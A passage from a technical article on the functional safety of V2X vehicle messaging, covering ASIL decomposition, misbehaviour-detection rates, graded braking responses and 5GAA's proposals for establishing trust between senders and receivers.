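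The 1.5 m figure matches the accuracy that engineers commonly quote from the standard for a sender's position, but they quote it as one standard deviation, so about a third of positions can be worse. The budgets are best treated as reasonable test settings, because a compliant sender is not guaranteed to meet them.

A limit of 1.5 m is tight enough to place a car in the correct lane but too loose for the pedestrian example, where the combined error must stay below 1.2 m.

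J2945/1 is also becoming less relevant. It was written for the older Wi-Fi-like radio, and SAE marked it "stabilized" in March 2026, meaning that SAE no longer regularly revises it. The counterpart for C-V2X radio is SAE's *Onboard System Requirements for LTE-V2X V2V Safety Communications* (2025). According to *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks* (2023), that standard also lengthens the interval between messages as traffic gets denser, so the age problem remains.

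Regulators have sometimes based limits on what sensors can achieve. A US rule proposed in the Federal Register (2017), which never became law, would have required a car to report its speed to within 0.28 m/s and, above 12.5 m/s, its heading to within 2 degrees. The agency argued that the speed requirement was technically feasible and that it knew of no wrong or missed warnings caused by speed errors in a large trial. It justified the heading requirement by what sensors could deliver. Yet a 2-degree error shifts a car's predicted path sideways by 3.5 m over 100 m, which is a full lane. A carmaker that wants its cars to brake based on such a prediction has to derive its own limit from the crash it is trying to prevent.

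The proposal also gave a sender 250 ms after detecting hard braking to transmit the flag that reports it. An age budget of 0.3 s doesn't include this time, because a message's age starts when the sender creates it. Together, the two limits allow a delay of 0.55 s, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 15 m.

European messages include an accuracy estimate at 95% confidence, which is too vague for a safety function. 5GAA points out that the standards don't specify the period over which a sender must meet the 95%. At ten messages a second, a sender's error could exceed the stated range once every two seconds on average and the sender would still comply. There is also no limit on how large the error can be.

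### What a network's figures promise

*Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios*, from the mobile telephony standards body 3GPP, specifies a maximum latency and a reliability for each use. Reliability here is the share of packets that arrive within the latency limit. The last column shows what each figure would mean for a sender that transmits ten times a second.

| Use | Maximum latency | Reliability | Range | One packet late or lost every |
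|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensor data, lower automation | 100 ms | 99% | 1,000 m | 10 s |
| Sharing sensor data, imminent collision | 10 ms | 99.99% | 50 m | 17 min |
| Aligning paths in an emergency | 3 ms | 99.999% | 500 m | 2.8 h |

These are design requirements for the radio system, and they don't guarantee that a particular operator achieves 99.999% at a particular junction. They also cover only transmission from sender to receiver. A better network makes information more up to date and complete, but not more accurate. If the roadside detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian, a network with 99.999% reliability delivers that false detection on time in 99,999 cases out of 100,000.

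A carmaker can't develop a public mobile network to automotive safety standards, and 5GAA doubts, for technical and economic reasons, that anyone ever will. It proposes treating the network as an "open channel" that may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any data. The equipment at both ends uses counters, timestamps and signatures to detect these faults. The safety requirement then applies to that equipment, which its makers control.

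If a car drives during an outage exactly as it would without the service, it loses only the service's benefit. 5GAA therefore considers outages tolerable as long as both ends monitor them safely. The strict limit is on how long an outage can go unnoticed, which should be no longer than the age budget. A roadside unit that transmits only when it detects someone can't meet this limit, because the car can't tell an outage from an empty street. The unit has to transmit regularly even when no one is there.

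The car also has to detect the outage itself. 5GAA found that networks' own recovery mechanisms are too slow for the most time-critical uses. 3GPP wants the network to tell a V2X service when its connection may soon get worse, which would let a car slow down or hand over to the driver in time. However, 3GPP leaves the accuracy of these predictions outside its scope.

The availability an operator should promise depends mostly on the benefit. 5GAA drafted a requirement that a given percentage of vehicles within a given range receive the message without error within a given time and in given traffic conditions, but left all the values open. For the roadside camera, the range and time come from the crash geometry, and the percentage must be derived from an overall target. A city that wants to protect 95% of hidden pedestrians might allow 2% for equipment outages (about a week a year), 2% for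 people the detector misses and 1% for messages that arrive too late.

### How rare a false action has to be

ISO 26262 sets targets for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out or radiation flipping a memory bit. At ASIL D, these failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour). At ASIL C, the target is less than once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The standard recommends the same figure for ASIL B and gives none for ASIL A.

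Engineers can work with such targets because they know roughly how often each type of component fails and can add up the rates. But a learned detector's error rate depends on what is in the street, not on hours of operation. If it mistakes a certain litter bin for a pedestrian, it will probably do so whenever it gets a similar image. ISO 26262 treats software flaws as systematic and sets no failure rate for them, while ISO 21448 leaves the developer to choose and justify a target.

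The hardware figure is still a useful measure of how much a safety goal demands. Suppose a car is in range of 100 senders, each transmitting ten messages a second, and may take one dangerous false action in 10 million hours:

100 × 10 × 3,600 = 3.6 million messages per hour

10⁻⁷ ÷ 3.6 million ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

The limit is about 3 dangerous false actions per 100 trillion messages. No detector is close to this reliable on its own. The camera-based design that Guo and colleagues tested in simulation reported 4.5 nonexistent vehicles per frame. If every false detection made the car brake, even a detector with one false detection per million messages would exceed the limit by a factor of more than 30 million.

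Most invented objects would not cause a safety failure, because the object has to lie in the car's path, at a distance where the software would react, while another vehicle follows closely behind. In 60 of Wu and colleagues' 112 simulated scenes, the car made at least one decision with incorrect information about the traffic, but the communication caused a safety failure in only one of those 60.

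Counting messages also overstates the number of independent chances for error, because successive messages about the same scene tend to be right or wrong together. For the roadside camera, counting passes makes more sense. A car that passes ten equipped junctions an hour would be allowed at most one dangerous false action per 100 million passes. This limit is still extremely strict, and demonstrating it by driving alone would take tens of millions of hours.

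An average error rate over all junctions can hide a high rate at one of them. If the system mistakes a litter bin at one junction for a pedestrian all day, every approaching car receives the false detection. The operator therefore needs a limit for each junction as well as for the whole network.

Broadcasting causes a similar problem for ordinary hardware. If each of the 100 senders transmits a dangerous false message once in 10 million hours, each meets the ASIL C target, but the receiver gets one every 100,000 hours. Most of those senders will be behind the car or on another road, so the actual increase is less than a hundredfold, but the limit allotted to each sender still has to be stricter than the ASIL C target.

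### What can close the gap

A receiver can wait until several messages in a row report the same hazard. However, camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. If the chance of recurrence is 90%, 81% of false detections last for at least three images, and requiring three matching messages removes only 19% of them. If errors were instead independent and occurred in one message in a million, three in a row would occur once in 10¹⁸ messages, which is far better than the target. Waiting is worthwhile against brief errors, such as a momentary reflection, but here it takes 0.2 s, almost a third of the 0.67 s available.

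Another method is to require agreement between independent sources. Suppose two detectors each report a false pedestrian on one pass in 10,000. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on one pass in 100 million, which is the target above. If 5% of the errors have a cause that affects both detectors, they are wrong together on at least one pass in 200,000, about 500 times as often. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Making each detector slightly better hardly helps in this case, so engineers have to find what the detectors share.

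V2X systems share a great deal:

- Two roadside units may run the same detector, trained on the same images.
- Two cars in the same street may receive the same reflected satellite signals.
- Low sun can blind every camera that faces it.
- A relayed report may repeat the original camera's mistake.
- An intruder who controls one unit controls every message it sends.

In 5GAA's hard-braking warning example, a receiver could compare the event message with the sender's earlier awareness messages, but a fault in the sender's positioning would corrupt both, so a match would be weak evidence that they are correct. Comparing different pieces of information within one message has the same weakness, because they pass through the same software and radio.

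Using different types of sensors can remove a shared cause of error even when the sensors are side by side. A second camera on the tilted pole would make the same 1 m error as the first. A lidar measures distance directly, so the same tilt shifts its estimate by only about 2 cm. The camera and lidar could still fail together if they used the same clock, power supply or computer.

Requiring two sensors to agree before the system acts also increases the number of pedestrians it misses. If each sensor independently misses one hidden pedestrian in 100, the system misses about two in 100.

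Limiting the receiver's authority to brake is the most promising method, because it doesn't require the detector to be right. With braking capped at 3.5 m/s², a false pedestrian in the earlier example was rated ASIL A, for which ISO 26262 sets no hardware failure rate. The demanding target then applies to the part that enforces the cap. Because that part is ordinary electronics and conventional software, engineers can calculate its hardware failures and apply established development methods. The cap could also vary. 5GAA suggests that a receiver might brake less hard when it doesn't fully trust a message. Limiting the braking lengthens the stopping distance when the pedestrian is real.

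### Splitting an ASIL between components

ISO 26262 has a formal procedure for using redundancy, called ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two, assign them to different components, and develop each component to a lower ASIL. Each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so that the safety goal is violated only if both fail. The standard permits only certain combinations of ASILs for the two components.

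| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

When two components split a safety requirement, their levels add up to the original level, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so "B(C)" means a component developed to ASIL B as part of an ASIL C requirement. Decomposition lowers the rigour of development but does not change the target for random hardware failures, so two components that split an ASIL C requirement must together still meet 10⁻⁷ per hour.

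The procedure is valid only if the two components are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show that no single cause can make both fail, and that a failure in one can't spread to the other. If they can't show this, both components keep the original level.

The hard-braking warning suits decomposition well. A car normally detects hard braking from its brake and motion data. 5GAA proposes adding a simple monitor, separate from the main V2X software and with its own accelerometer, to check that the car is slowing down. For an ASIL C requirement, the main system could be developed to ASIL B(C) and the monitor to ASIL A(C), provided that they share no sensor, power supply or processor whose failure could make both wrong.

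5GAA describes two places for the monitor. It can inspect each message before the radio transmits it, which stops false messages but misses errors that the radio introduces afterwards. Or it can listen to the car's own transmissions with a separate receiver. This also catches those errors, but at least one false message gets out before the monitor can stop the rest.

The pedestrian service is harder because the parked van blocks the view of the approaching car's own camera, the obvious second component. A lidar on the roadside pole, with its own power supply and computer, could be used instead. But a lidar usually needs a learned detector too, and following an ASIL B process doesn't by itself show that such a detector recognises pedestrians well enough.

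The C + QM combination would let the developer keep the learned detector at QM and rely entirely on a conventional checker for safety, but this works only if the checker can prevent the hazard alone. A conventional program can enforce a braking limit but can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a litter bin.

Decomposition across two companies also requires them to agree on who does what. The sender's designer may assume that receivers will confirm every message, while the receiver's designer assumes that senders transmit only true ones, and then neither builds the check. 5GAA suggests that an industry standard could forbid the sender's designer from assuming any confirmation by the receiver. The receiver would also need to know the level to which the sender was developed. 5GAA proposes showing this either through special certificates for senders whose data meet ASIL B or through a message field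 that gives each data item's ASIL. The field is more flexible because a sender could lower the stated level when, for example, its satellite reception is poor, but it would require a change to the message standards.

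## Checking a message before acting on it

The receiving vehicle is the one that brakes, so it has to decide whether to rely on a message, regardless of what the sender states about its own reliability. It can run six checks, starting with quick ones that catch only crude errors. The later checks give better evidence but can take longer than the situation allows.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Time needed |
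|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and permission | Outsiders, altered messages, and senders using a message type they have no right to use | Errors and lies from an authorised sender | About 1 ms or less |
| Freshness | Messages older than the age limit | False content with a new timestamp; clock errors | Negligible |
| Physical plausibility | Impossible speeds, positions or sizes | Anything false but possible | Negligible |
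| Sender's history | Sudden jumps; an event that contradicts the sender's own movement | A constant error; a consistent lie; a sender heard for the first time | 0.1 s or more |
| Other senders | An object that only one of several observers reports or leaves out | Places that only one sender can see; errors that senders share | 0.1 s to about 1 s |
| The car's own sensors | Most false objects in plain view | Anything hidden | Until the view opens |

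A receiver in range of 100 senders that each transmit ten messages a second has 1 ms per signature if it verifies them all. It can gain time by verifying only the messages that concern its own path. Each certificate lists what its holder may sign, so the permission check stops a private car from posing as a traffic light. ETSI's *TS 103 096-2* (2024) contains tests of how stations handle awareness and event messages with invalid headers or signatures.

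A plausibility check rejects a pedestrian reported as moving at 15 m/s, but accepts a litter bin reported as a person standing still. For collective perception, the receiver can also check that each object lies within the range of the sensor that supposedly detected it, but this check relies on the range the sender states. Ansari and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose sensors reach 100 m, but who claims a range of 200 m and reports an object at 190 m. A receiver on its own can't disprove this.

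A history check can, for example, compare a hard-braking warning with the sender's other messages. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² slows by 1.4 m/s in 0.2 s, so its next two awareness messages should report a clearly lower speed. If they don't, the warning is probably false. However, a following car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m while waiting for those messages, and an attacker can fake the lower speed too. 5GAA adds that the sender may have recently changed its pseudonym, which breaks the link to its earlier messages.

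Nearby cars can support a hard-braking warning by sending their own, or by sending awareness messages that show them slowing sharply. 5GAA also mentions an earlier notice that a traffic jam ends at that place, which makes sudden braking more believable. These messages describe slightly different moments, so the receiver has to predict all the positions for one common time before comparing them. The work grows with the number of objects, and *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026) warns that decoding and fusing them may exceed what a receiver can do in real time.

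A car's own sensors can contradict a message only if they can see the place it describes. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) proposes judging the reliability of shared perception separately for each small area of the road, since it may vary from one area to the next. A receiving car can similarly track which places it sees are empty, which are occupied, and which are hidden from it. It can dismiss a report of a pedestrian in a place it sees is empty, but if the place is hidden, its camera's failure to detect anyone there is not evidence against the report.

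### Rules and learned detectors

Misbehaviour detection checks a message's content. ETSI's *TS 103 759* (2026) describes how a vehicle organises these checks. Each detector looks for one kind of inconsistency, using incoming messages together with sensor and map data. A second stage combines the detectors' results and decides whether the message is suspicious. ETSI counts accidental faults as well as attacks as misbehaviour, which is sensible because the receiver usually can't tell them apart.

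The specification covers reports to a central authority and leaves the vehicle's own reaction out of scope. Its example detectors are for awareness and event messages, so a company building the pedestrian service has to design its own for collective perception.

Most simple detectors are rules with a threshold. The test descriptions in ETSI's *TS 103 918* (2023) include detectors for the speed, position and acceleration in awareness messages, and for how often a sender transmits. An engineer can read these rules, work out what they will miss and test them at their limits. Tightening a threshold catches more false messages from attackers, but it also flags more cars that merely have poor satellite reception.

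A learned detector classifies a series of messages from one sender after training on examples labelled honest or false. It can detect combinations of small oddities that no written rule covers. Many researchers train on VeReMi, a set of simulated vehicle messages that originally covered five ways of falsifying a position. Gaber and colleagues describe a successor, VeReMi NextGen, with 15 attacks on European awareness messages. Its creators edit the attacks into recorded traffic, which makes new ones easy to add, but the recorded cars don't react to the false messages.

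Real messages also go missing, and an attacker can exploit the gaps. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained a detector by rewarding correct classifications and penalising wrong ones, with the heaviest penalty for a missed attack. They deleted up to 20% of the values in the VeReMi dataset. The detector was more robust than a standard decision-tree method when the gaps were accidental, but it became easy to evade when an attacker filled them with values close to the statistical average.

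### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* offers the most useful recent comparison for collective perception and proposes a method called SABER. For each sender and each object, SABER keeps a running score of how often the sender contradicts the others. Suppose honest senders do this in 5% of frames and the method is set to detect senders who do it in 50%. Each contradiction then adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, to the score, and each agreement subtracts 0.64, though the score never falls below zero. A high score triggers a closer examination, in which only the other senders' evidence counts. This exclusion is essential, because counting a sender's own reports as evidence about itself reduced detection at the same threshold to 5.5% for removed objects and to zero for invented ones.

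The table shows results on OPV2V, the simulated dataset, for attacks that target one object for ten frames, or about a second. MATE, from 2025, combines the evidence about all of a sender's objects into one score.

| What the cars share | Attack | SABER: attackers flagged | SABER: honest senders flagged | MATE: attackers flagged | MATE: honest senders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of objects | Invented object | 100% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
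| Lists of objects | Removed object | 90.3% | 3.5% | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Features | Invented object | 87.6% | 1.4% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| Features | Removed object | 85.9% | 1.3% | 94.7% | 26.0% |

SABER sets its thresholds from honest traffic and needs no examples of attacks, so it has a reasonable chance of detecting attacks its designers didn't foresee. But it detects attacks slowly. For invented objects in shared lists, detection improves sharply as the attack lengthens from seven frames to ten. In the roadside-camera example, only 0.67 s is available for everything between the image and the receiver. An attack of one or two frames may be over before the closer examination starts. SABER also needs honest observers of the same place. If there is only one, it may be unable to identify whether that observer or the attacker is sending false data.

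CAD, the defence in which cars exchange maps of free and occupied space, has the same limitation. It is also weaker against removed objects than its overall figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues report true-positive rates of 80 to 85% for invented objects but only 38 to 43% for removed ones.

Learned detectors can do much worse on V2X messages than their headline results imply. *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) describes a small neural network that caught 62.6% of the false messages in the VeReMi dataset. Its "true skill statistic" (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) was only 0.05, so it must also have flagged about 58% of the genuine messages, which is little better than flagging at random. The learned detectors tested in the paper were also close to guessing on types of attack missing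 from their training. Yet the paper's simulation of road traffic assumes 99.9% detection and 0.1% false positives, the rates the network achieved on attacks against a car's internal wiring.

Processing time is not the obstacle here, since the network needs less than 50 microseconds per message on a desktop processor.

Some studies use measures that don't show how often a detector raises false alarms. Sedar and Kalalas report an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting senders that repeat a fixed position, with a fifth of the values missing at random. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.) Those two scores are compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 50%, so a carmaker should ask for that rate before using such a detector.

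### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if bad messages are rare. Suppose it catches 91.5% of bad messages and wrongly flags 3% of good ones, as CAD did in simulation, and that one message in 100,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags on average 0.915 bad ones and 3,000 good ones:

3,000 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 3,300

About one alarm in 3,300 is real. A car that receives 1,000 messages a second would get 30 false alarms every second. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

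The receiver can still use such a detector if it applies it only to messages that call for braking. Most messages describe ordinary traffic and don't affect how the car drives. False messages may be a much larger share of those that call for braking, because real emergencies are rare. If one in 100 of these braking messages is false, about one in four of those the same detector flags will actually be false.

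It can also combine different checks. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a message is bad by 30.5, which is 91.5 divided by 3. Four independent alarms of that strength would raise the probability from one in 100,000 to about 90%. Four alarms from the same detector on successive frames would raise it far less, because they aren't independent.

A car should respond mildly when the detector flags a message, because most alarms are false. If it discards every flagged message, it loses 3% of the genuine warnings, whereas a weaker response keeps some of their benefit. It can also store the evidence and report it. It must not brake because of the alarm itself, since false alarms would then become another cause of false braking.

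### Whether to wait for confirmation

5GAA sets out two safety concepts for the hard-braking warning. In one, the receiver waits for other evidence before it fully acts on the message. In the other, it acts on the message alone. 5GAA doesn't choose between them and expects companies to disagree.

The argument for acting on an unconfirmed message is that V2X is most valuable where the car's own sensors can't see. If the second car waits for its radar to detect that the truck ahead is slowing, it brakes at about the same time as it would without V2X. Other senders often can't confirm the message either, because most cars have no V2X radio. In the pedestrian example, waiting for the car's own camera leads to a collision. The simulations of obstructed crossings also support early braking, provided the message is true.

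The reasons to confirm a message before acting on it are the higher hazard rating of unintended hard braking and the frequency of errors in shared data. Confirmation also makes the engineering easier, because a sufficiently independent second source allows ASIL decomposition. If a vehicle acts on the message alone, the sender must meet the full requirement, and the receiver needs some proof that it does.

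Whether a car should confirm a message before acting on it depends on what happens if the message is false. 5GAA observes that where acting has no downside, trust hardly matters and the car may as well act. A car that stops for a litter bin wastes a few seconds if nobody is behind it, but may cause a collision if another car is 12 m behind. Requiring confirmation for every response gives up most of the benefit of V2X, so it seems better to require it only for responses that could injure someone if the message were false.

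### Graded responses

Better evidence for a message justifies a stronger response. Between ignoring the message and braking fully, a receiver can prepare the brakes, warn the driver, or slow gently. Preparing the brakes means building up pressure without slowing the car, which shortens the delay if braking becomes necessary and does no harm if it doesn't.

Hasan and colleagues, whose automated car slows down gently for an outside report and leaves emergency braking to its own sensors, give an exact rule for when to start. Let *r* be the range at which the car's sensors detect a hazard, *v* its current speed, *c* the cautious speed and *a* a comfortable deceleration. The car starts to slow when the reported hazard is farther away than *r* but no farther than

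r + (v² − c²) ÷ 2a

With a range of 75 m and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², a car that has to slow from 90 to 60 km/h would begin braking 191 m from the hazard.

In simulations of a stationary obstacle on a motorway, with ten runs for each set-up, slowing early raised the time to collision from 3.1 to 4.5 s and reduced the average deceleration needed to stop from 3.3 to 1.3 m/s². When the hazard was 50 m closer than reported, the figures were still 3.7 s and 2.0 m/s².

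The team argued that a false report causes no rear-end collision because the braking is comfortable, but they didn't simulate this. A rough calculation supports their claim. Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h reduces the speed by 8.3 m/s, so a driver behind who copies the manoeuvre loses 8.3 m of the gap for each second of delay. A driver who starts 0.9 s (22.5 m) behind would have to react 2.7 s late to cause a collision.

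The rule needs changing before it can work in towns. It applies only to hazards beyond the range of the car's sensors, and it returns the car to normal driving when a reported hazard comes within range and the sensors haven't detected it. The pedestrian behind the van is 30 m away, within range but hidden, so under the published rule the car would continue at full speed. The test should be whether the car's sensors have a clear view of the reported place, whatever the distance.

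### A monitor between the software and the brakes

A learned component may decide how to respond to a message, and nobody can list everything it might request. Engineers can limit the damage with a small conventional program, between that component and the brakes, which checks each request against a few fixed rules. For a car that receives V2X messages, these could be:

- A message can lower the car's speed but never raise it.
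- Braking stays below a cap until the car's own sensors confirm the hazard.
- A request for harder braking expires after a short time unless a fresh message renews it.

In Gaber and colleagues' simulation, which had no such limits, a false message raised a car's target speed to 18 m/s, causing it to accelerate into a stationary vehicle. The first rule would have blocked that command.

The braking cap can depend on what a rear-facing radar detects behind the car. The values in the table are for two cars travelling at 50 km/h, assuming the driver behind reacts after 1.375 s and brakes at 7 m/s².

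| Distance to the car behind | Hardest braking that avoids a collision |
|---|---|
| 7 m (0.5 s) | 3.6 m/s² |
| 12.5 m (0.9 s) | 4.7 m/s² |
| 20 m (1.4 s) or more | 7 m/s² |

The earlier fixed cap of 3.5 m/s² therefore suits cases when the driver behind is following very closely, and a car with nobody behind it could safely brake much harder. A real monitor would need some margin, because these values let the cars come within centimetres of each other, and trucks and wet roads need longer distances.

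The monitor has to be independent of the component it limits, because if both calculate the gap from the same false message, both will get it wrong. The monitor should use the car's own radar and wheel-speed sensors, and run on hardware that a fault in the learned component can't affect. It can only prevent excessive braking; it can't detect a pedestrian the learned component has missed.

### When falling back is dangerous

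Designers often plan for a system in doubt to switch to a fail-safe mode, such as stopping or handing control back to the driver, but an attacker can exploit this. In an example from Ansari and colleagues, a car gives its own sensors and V2X messages equal weight and enters fail-safe mode when they conflict. The attacker invents several vehicles ahead and then sends a false hard-braking message. The car correctly detects the conflict, but if its fail-safe mode is to stop in the lane, the attacker has still made it brake on a clear road.

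A fallback can also end a useful response too early. If the radio link fails while a car is slowing for the hidden pedestrian, and its software treats the missing messages as the end of the hazard, the car releases the brakes and may accelerate towards someone about to step out. It should keep the lower speed until its own sensors can see where the pedestrian might step out. When a braking request expires, the car must therefore stop braking hard without returning to its original speed.

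The danger is greatest for a vehicle that drives differently because it has V2X. Two trucks in a platoon might travel at 80 km/h, 10 m apart. With a radio link, the second truck starts to brake 0.1 s after the first and uses up about 2 m of the gap. If the link fails, the second truck has to rely on radar. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, it needs 11 m, so it is immediately too close. Braking sharply to open the gap could endanger the traffic behind. The second truck needs to detect a weakening link early and drop back gradually, or keep a gap that is safe without the radio.

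Handing over to the driver takes several seconds, so it does not help with a hazard two seconds away. The safe fallback depends on the situation, and often it is for the car to continue at a moderate speed using its own sensors.

### The roadside camera's message

The pedestrian message passes the first three checks whether it describes a real person or a litter bin. The unit's earlier messages show the same object in a consistent place, which rules out little beyond a momentary glitch. No other sender can see behind the van, and neither can the approaching car, so even after all six checks the receiver depends on the roadside detector being right.

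The next table compares responses at 50 km/h when the message arrives 30 m before the reported pedestrian and another car is 12.5 m behind. The assumed reaction time is 0.5 s, or 0.3 s if the brakes have been prepared. In every row except the one for warning the driver, the car brakes fully once its own camera detects a real pedestrian.

| Response to the message | Real pedestrian | Litter bin |
|---|---|---|
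| Ignore | Hit at 29 km/h | No effect |
| Prepare the brakes | Hit at 18 km/h | No noticeable effect |
| Warn the driver | Hit at 29 km/h | Driver may brake hard |
| Slow at 3.5 m/s² | Car stops about 3 m short | Car behind stays about 6 m clear |
| Brake at 7 m/s² | Car stops about 9 m short | Car behind hits it at about 35 km/h |

The warning doesn't help here, because a driver who needs 1.5 s to react starts braking at the same moment as a car that waits for its own camera. Slowing gently is the best response because it avoids a collision in both columns. The car can slow before its own camera shows whether the pedestrian is real. The remaining drawback is that every passing car slows for a bin that the detector keeps reporting as a pedestrian.

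At 60 km/h, gentle slowing only reduces the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian, from 52 to 32 km/h. Preventing the collision requires full braking on the message alone. The monitor could allow full braking if the radar shows no vehicle within about 23 m behind. If a car is closer than that, no response is safe both when the message is true and when it is false.

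## Deciding which senders to trust

The receiving car can't confirm the message about the hidden pedestrian. To brake harder than a cautious limit allows, it would need information about the sender, such as how well the sender's detector works at night and who tested it. The receiving car's maker has to justify the braking, although another company built the detector and a city installed it. 5GAA wants responsibility to stay as close as possible to the side that acts, and concludes that this side should get as much information as it needs to decide.

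5GAA's 2025 proposal for "mutual trust" sets out what information a receiver needs to trust a message and how it could get that information. In 5GAA's sense, a receiver trusts a message when it has grounds for relying on the content in a safety function. Those grounds include how the manufacturer designed the sender's equipment and how the operator maintains it, which can't be learned from a signature.

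### What the receiver needs to know

The receiver first needs to know the limits of the sender's sensors. 5GAA gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control uses a sensor tuned to detect objects straight ahead and measure their speed along the road. Sideways speed and blind spots at the edges hardly matter for cruise control, but they matter a great deal if another car wants to use the same data for lane keeping.

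Suppose the sensor covers 10 degrees to either side. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, it doesn't cover the middle of the next lane until about 20 m ahead, so a car closer than that may be missing from the data even when the sensor is working properly. If the receiver has information about the blind spot, it can fill the gap from another source or ignore the data. Similarly, a roadside camera that a city may have aimed at the traffic lanes to count waiting cars could do that job perfectly and still miss half the pavement.

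A data sheet is a poor guide to these limits. When NREL, a US government laboratory, tested roadside sensors, the lidar detected objects over a shorter range than its specification stated. Two of the radars were angled more steeply, so they detected more pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but they also produced many incorrect detections.

The receiver also needs to know whether the sender is inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. A camera may be reliable by day and much less so at night or in fog. 5GAA proposes that the sender check this itself, because the weather at the camera may differ from the weather at the car. Both sides then need the same definition of terms such as "heavy rain". The sender also has to detect reliably that it has left its domain, because a camera that can't detect fog will keep reporting that conditions are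 fine.

How a sender uses its own data is indirect evidence of the data's quality. 5GAA reasons that a car able to drive itself, at least under some conditions, probably produces more reliable data than one that only displays warnings. This reasoning applies only to the data the car uses to drive itself, and only under the conditions in which it can do so. It doesn't help assess the roadside camera, because the roadside unit doesn't drive and its own use of the data doesn't injure anyone at the junction.

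Finally, the receiver needs to know the condition of the components that produced the message. The standard awareness and collective perception messages have no field for this yet. 5GAA prefers that a faulty sender keep transmitting and report its condition rather than stop. The receiver can then use the data for a minor purpose, such as checking its own sensors, and can tell a faulty sender from a broken radio link.

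### Facts that change at different speeds

5GAA divides these facts by how often they change, because a sender doesn't need to repeat fixed details, such as a camera's position 6 m up a pole, ten times a second.

| Type of fact | Examples for the roadside camera | How 5GAA would send it |
|---|---|---|
| Static | ASIL of the components, sensor type, blind spots from fixed objects | Once, in a certificate at first contact |
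| Slow-changing | Inside or outside the operational design domain | In a special event message at each change |
| Fast-changing | Position accuracy, component health | In every message |

The weakness of the middle row is that a car can miss the unit's announcement of the change, either because the message was lost or because the car was out of range, as it would be if it arrived an hour after the fog. The car would then treat the camera as still within its limits. The unit could repeat the announcement, but a single bit in every message seems safer.

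"Static" is also a questionable label for a learned component. If the supplier retrains the detector and installs the new version, the unit keeps the same camera and ASIL but may make different mistakes. A certificate should therefore name the software version it covers and lapse when that version changes.

The sender could broadcast the static facts or supply them on request. From a request, the sender learns what the receiver intends to do and can tailor its data or decline to take part, but the exchange takes several messages. A car that comes into range 300 m before the junction has ample time for this, about 22 s at 50 km/h. The hard-braking warning is harder, because the braking car may have just come into range or just changed its pseudonym. 5GAA would repeat the exchange after each pseudonym change.

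5GAA compares the two methods and counts the sender's lack of commitment as an advantage of broadcasting. This is an advantage for the sender, but a carmaker whose car brakes in response to the data would presumably prefer a commitment.

### Evidence, a label or a certificate

Sending all the evidence is unrealistic, according to 5GAA, for four reasons.

The most obvious problem is volume, because a detailed description of an operational design domain could make a message orders of magnitude larger. If a 400-byte message grew a hundredfold and went out ten times a second, each sender would need 3.2 Mbit/s. The Wi-Fi-like radio usually runs at 6 Mbit/s, shared by every station in range, so two such senders would overload it.

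Privacy is another obstacle. If one car in 1,000 has a particular combination of sensors and software, an observer who records that combination can usually recognise the car after it changes its pseudonym. The chance that any of 100 other cars nearby has the same combination is only about 10%. Detailed descriptions of a car's sensors and software could also help an attacker choose a target.

Senders may also refuse to accept liability for what they state about themselves. If a city broadcasts "this camera detects 98% of pedestrians", a lawyer can quote that claim after a crash. Some of the evidence is a trade secret. To interpret a sender's internal state, such as "tracking, degraded", the receiver would have to know how the software moves between states, which a supplier is unlikely to publish.

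5GAA compares three ways around these obstacles.

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send evidence only when necessary | Less data | The receiver may lack a fact at the critical moment |
| Send a class label | Little data to send or process, and the design stays secret | The industry has to agree on the classes |
| Certify at vehicle approval | An independent body has checked the claims | Many organisations and governments have to cooperate |

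A label is convenient but can hide the mismatch in the cruise-control example, because a sensor could belong in the top class for following a car and the bottom class for lane keeping. 5GAA proposes that carmakers, road operators and regulators agree on a catalogue of contexts, with a separate rating for each context. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to generate or interpret the context information.

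Certification provides the strongest evidence, because the receiver no longer depends on the sender's own claims. In 5GAA's version, the body that approves the vehicle checks whether the maker took the measures required for a given ASIL, and issues a certificate that the vehicle presents to others. 5GAA suggests using certificates for static facts and messages for live data. That seems right for the hard-braking warning, where the sender is a vehicle that already goes through approval. The roadside camera gets no such approval, so someone would have to create an equivalent process for it. Even then, a certificate can't show that the camera's pole is still upright months later.

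The level of proof should depend on how the receiver uses the data. 5GAA illustrates this with Group Start, a service for automated vehicles waiting at a traffic light. The vehicles declare their braking and acceleration abilities, a control centre sorts them into groups, and each group sets off together. If the lead vehicle moves off based only on the traffic-light message, that message needs a high level of trust. The same information needs less trust when it is sent to the control centre for monitoring. The vehicles' declarations matter too, because a vehicle that overstates its abilities may join a group whose manoeuvre it can't follow.

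### Compliance by self-declaration

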